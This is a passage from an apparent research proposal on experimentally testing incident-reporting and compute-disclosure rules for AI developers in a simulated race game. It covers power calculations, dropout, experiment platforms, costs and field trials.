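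Using teams also increases the number of participants needed. If three people run each firm and decide together, a race needs twelve people but still counts as one observation. The basic experiment grows from 512 people to 1,536, and the version designed to detect an interaction of equal size grows from about 2,000 to about 6,000. Teams might behave more predictably than individuals, which would reduce the number of races needed, but an experimenter can't assume that before testing it.

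Testing whether a rule works differently on teams means testing for an interaction. If the difference were as large as the rule's average effect, detecting it would take about 500 races, half of them with teams, and about 4,000 people.

### What would count against each rule?

With neither rule, players learn nothing about their rivals' moves and can't retaliate, so selfish players would choose Unsafe in every round. Real people will probably choose it less often, so the predictions worth testing are about differences between treatments.

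| Treatment | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | The most Unsafe play | So little Unsafe play that no rule could improve on it |
| Reporting only | Firms report most incidents and choose Unsafe less often | Firms hide most incidents, or reporting cuts Unsafe play by less than 3 points |
| Disclosure only | Firms choose Unsafe less often because high figures bring retaliation | Disclosure cuts Unsafe play by less than 3 points, or raises it |
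| Both rules | The least Unsafe play, and as many reports as with reporting alone | No less Unsafe play than with one rule, or fewer reports |

The 3-point limit applies to the comparison between all 64 groups with a given rule and all 64 without it. The margin of error on that comparison is about 7 points either way, so an estimated fall of less than 3 points would rule out the 10-point fall the experimenter was looking for. This is a stronger conclusion than finding no significant effect, because a small experiment can miss even a large effect. Predictions about both rules together are harder to test because they require comparing two single treatments, with only 32 groups in each. That comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more.

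A rule could get firms to report incidents and still leave them worse off. Each report adds 5 units to the group's payoff, and each Unsafe move subtracts 8. Suppose firms report every incident but become careless because they expect warnings from others. If the share of Unsafe moves rises by more than about 16 percentage points, the firms earn less than they would without the rule.

Disclosure could also reduce Unsafe play for a reason other than fear of retaliation. If players treat rivals with high and low figures the same, something else is deterring them, and it may just be a dislike of being watched.

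The experimenter should register these limits before collecting data and run all four treatments at the same time, with the software randomly assigning each new group to a treatment.

### Keeping four strangers at their screens

In a group of four, one player who leaves can spoil the race for the other three. In the AI race experiment, 5 of the 350 people who started the race (1.4%) ran out of time during it. At that rate, about 6% of four-person groups would lose someone, as would about 16% of races with twelve people. Getting 128 complete groups of four would therefore mean starting about 136. A quarter of the AI race recruits never reached the race, so starting that many groups would require recruiting about 730 people. Longer races would probably lose more players.

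Software for live experiments has become much better at handling participants who stop responding. The AI race experiment ran on oTree, which economists use to program their own experiments. According to oTree's *Version history*, version 6.0 checks whether people waiting for a group are still active. Anyone who is inactive for two minutes has 15 seconds to respond before the program sends them to a separate page. They can come back, but the others don't have to wait for them.

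Some newer tools require little or no programming. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free platform, built mostly at Google DeepMind, on which psychologists ran an election experiment with 1,000 people in 250 groups of four. That is almost twice as many groups as the basic design needs and about half as many as the 2,000-person version needs. Experimenters can see which participants have gone quiet and remove them. One experimenter told Qian and colleagues that building the election task elsewhere would have taken two to three months. The four-firm race would still need some custom code for its incidents and compute figures. A three-player bargaining experiment on the same platform also needed custom code.

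*Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) presents a system that stores an experiment's pages, random assignment and matching rules in one file, which other researchers can inspect and run. If a player's partners never arrive, the system can give that player a solo task. An earlier version handled 2,234 people working in pairs. Ju and Aral co-founded the company behind the system, so their favourable comparison with other platforms needs checking. *The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler option, a platform with a button that copies all the settings of someone else's experiment. The platform also supports races that stop at random.

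Sharing the whole design this way would make it much easier for a sceptic to change one payoff and check whether the result still holds. This may be the experiment's most important feature, because every payoff in it is a guess.

### From strangers online to a real reporting scheme

An online experiment is the obvious first step because it is cheap. Paying 544 players £4 each for about 40 minutes, the same rate as in the AI race experiment, plus an average bonus of £4, would cost about £4,400 before the platform's fees. The experiment would show whether each rule moves behaviour in the predicted direction when people understand it and have money at stake. A rule that fails here might still work for companies, but its supporters would have to explain why companies would respond differently.

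The second check repeats the experiment with teams of three who discuss each decision, which is closer to how companies decide. Paying 1,536 people £12 each for a longer session would cost about £18,400, and getting twelve people online at once would be difficult to arrange. If money is short, the experimenter could drop whichever rule did worse online, but this would save little because testing one rule at the same precision takes almost as many races as testing two.

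If a rule affects teams in the same direction, the third check is to try it on people who work for AI developers. They know what an incident looks like and what their employer's lawyers would say about reporting one. There are too few of them to test a rule properly. Forty-eight volunteers make 12 races, and comparing six races with a rule to six without would reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.6 standard deviations, or 32 points. The experimenter would learn more by watching how the volunteers play and asking them why.

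Each employee could instead play against the recorded moves of three online players, as long as the instructions say so. Employees would then not influence one another, so 128 of them would provide 128 independent observations rather than 32. However, recorded rivals can't retaliate, so this version can show how employees respond to a report or a high compute figure but not whether cooperation lasts.

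Getting permission is a bigger problem than money at this stage, because employers may refuse to let employees take part or may want to see the results first. Employees also know that a regulator may read the results, so those who dislike reporting rules have a reason to play in a way that makes such a rule look useless. An experimenter could ask participants for their views on regulation beforehand and check whether those views predict how they play.

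The last check takes place inside a real scheme, in which several developers already send incident reports to a shared body. Five developers that all read the same reports count as a single independent group, so the experimenter can't apply the rule to some developers and compare them with the rest. The experimenter has to vary the rule across something smaller, such as types of incident. For example, the body could sort incidents into 40 types and pick 20 at random. For each of those 20, a developer could read the others' reports only if it reported its own incidents of that type. Every member could read all reports on the other 20 types.

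With 20 incident types in each group, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. Someone other than the developers would need to decide which type each incident belongs to, because the developers would otherwise report incidents under whichever type had the rule that suited them.

A real scheme could estimate how many incidents go unreported if its members let outside testers plant harmless flaws in systems not yet in public use. Suppose the testers plant 100 flaws, the developers' own records later show that staff found 60, and 30 are reported to the shared body. This would show that developers miss 40% of such flaws and report half of those they find. Planting flaws again after a new rule takes effect would show whether developers had responded by testing less.

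This step would probably take years. The members would need legal advice on what rivals may tell each other, an evaluator they all trust, and senior managers willing to let outsiders see how much their staff miss. The developers that agree to all this are likely to be the more careful ones.
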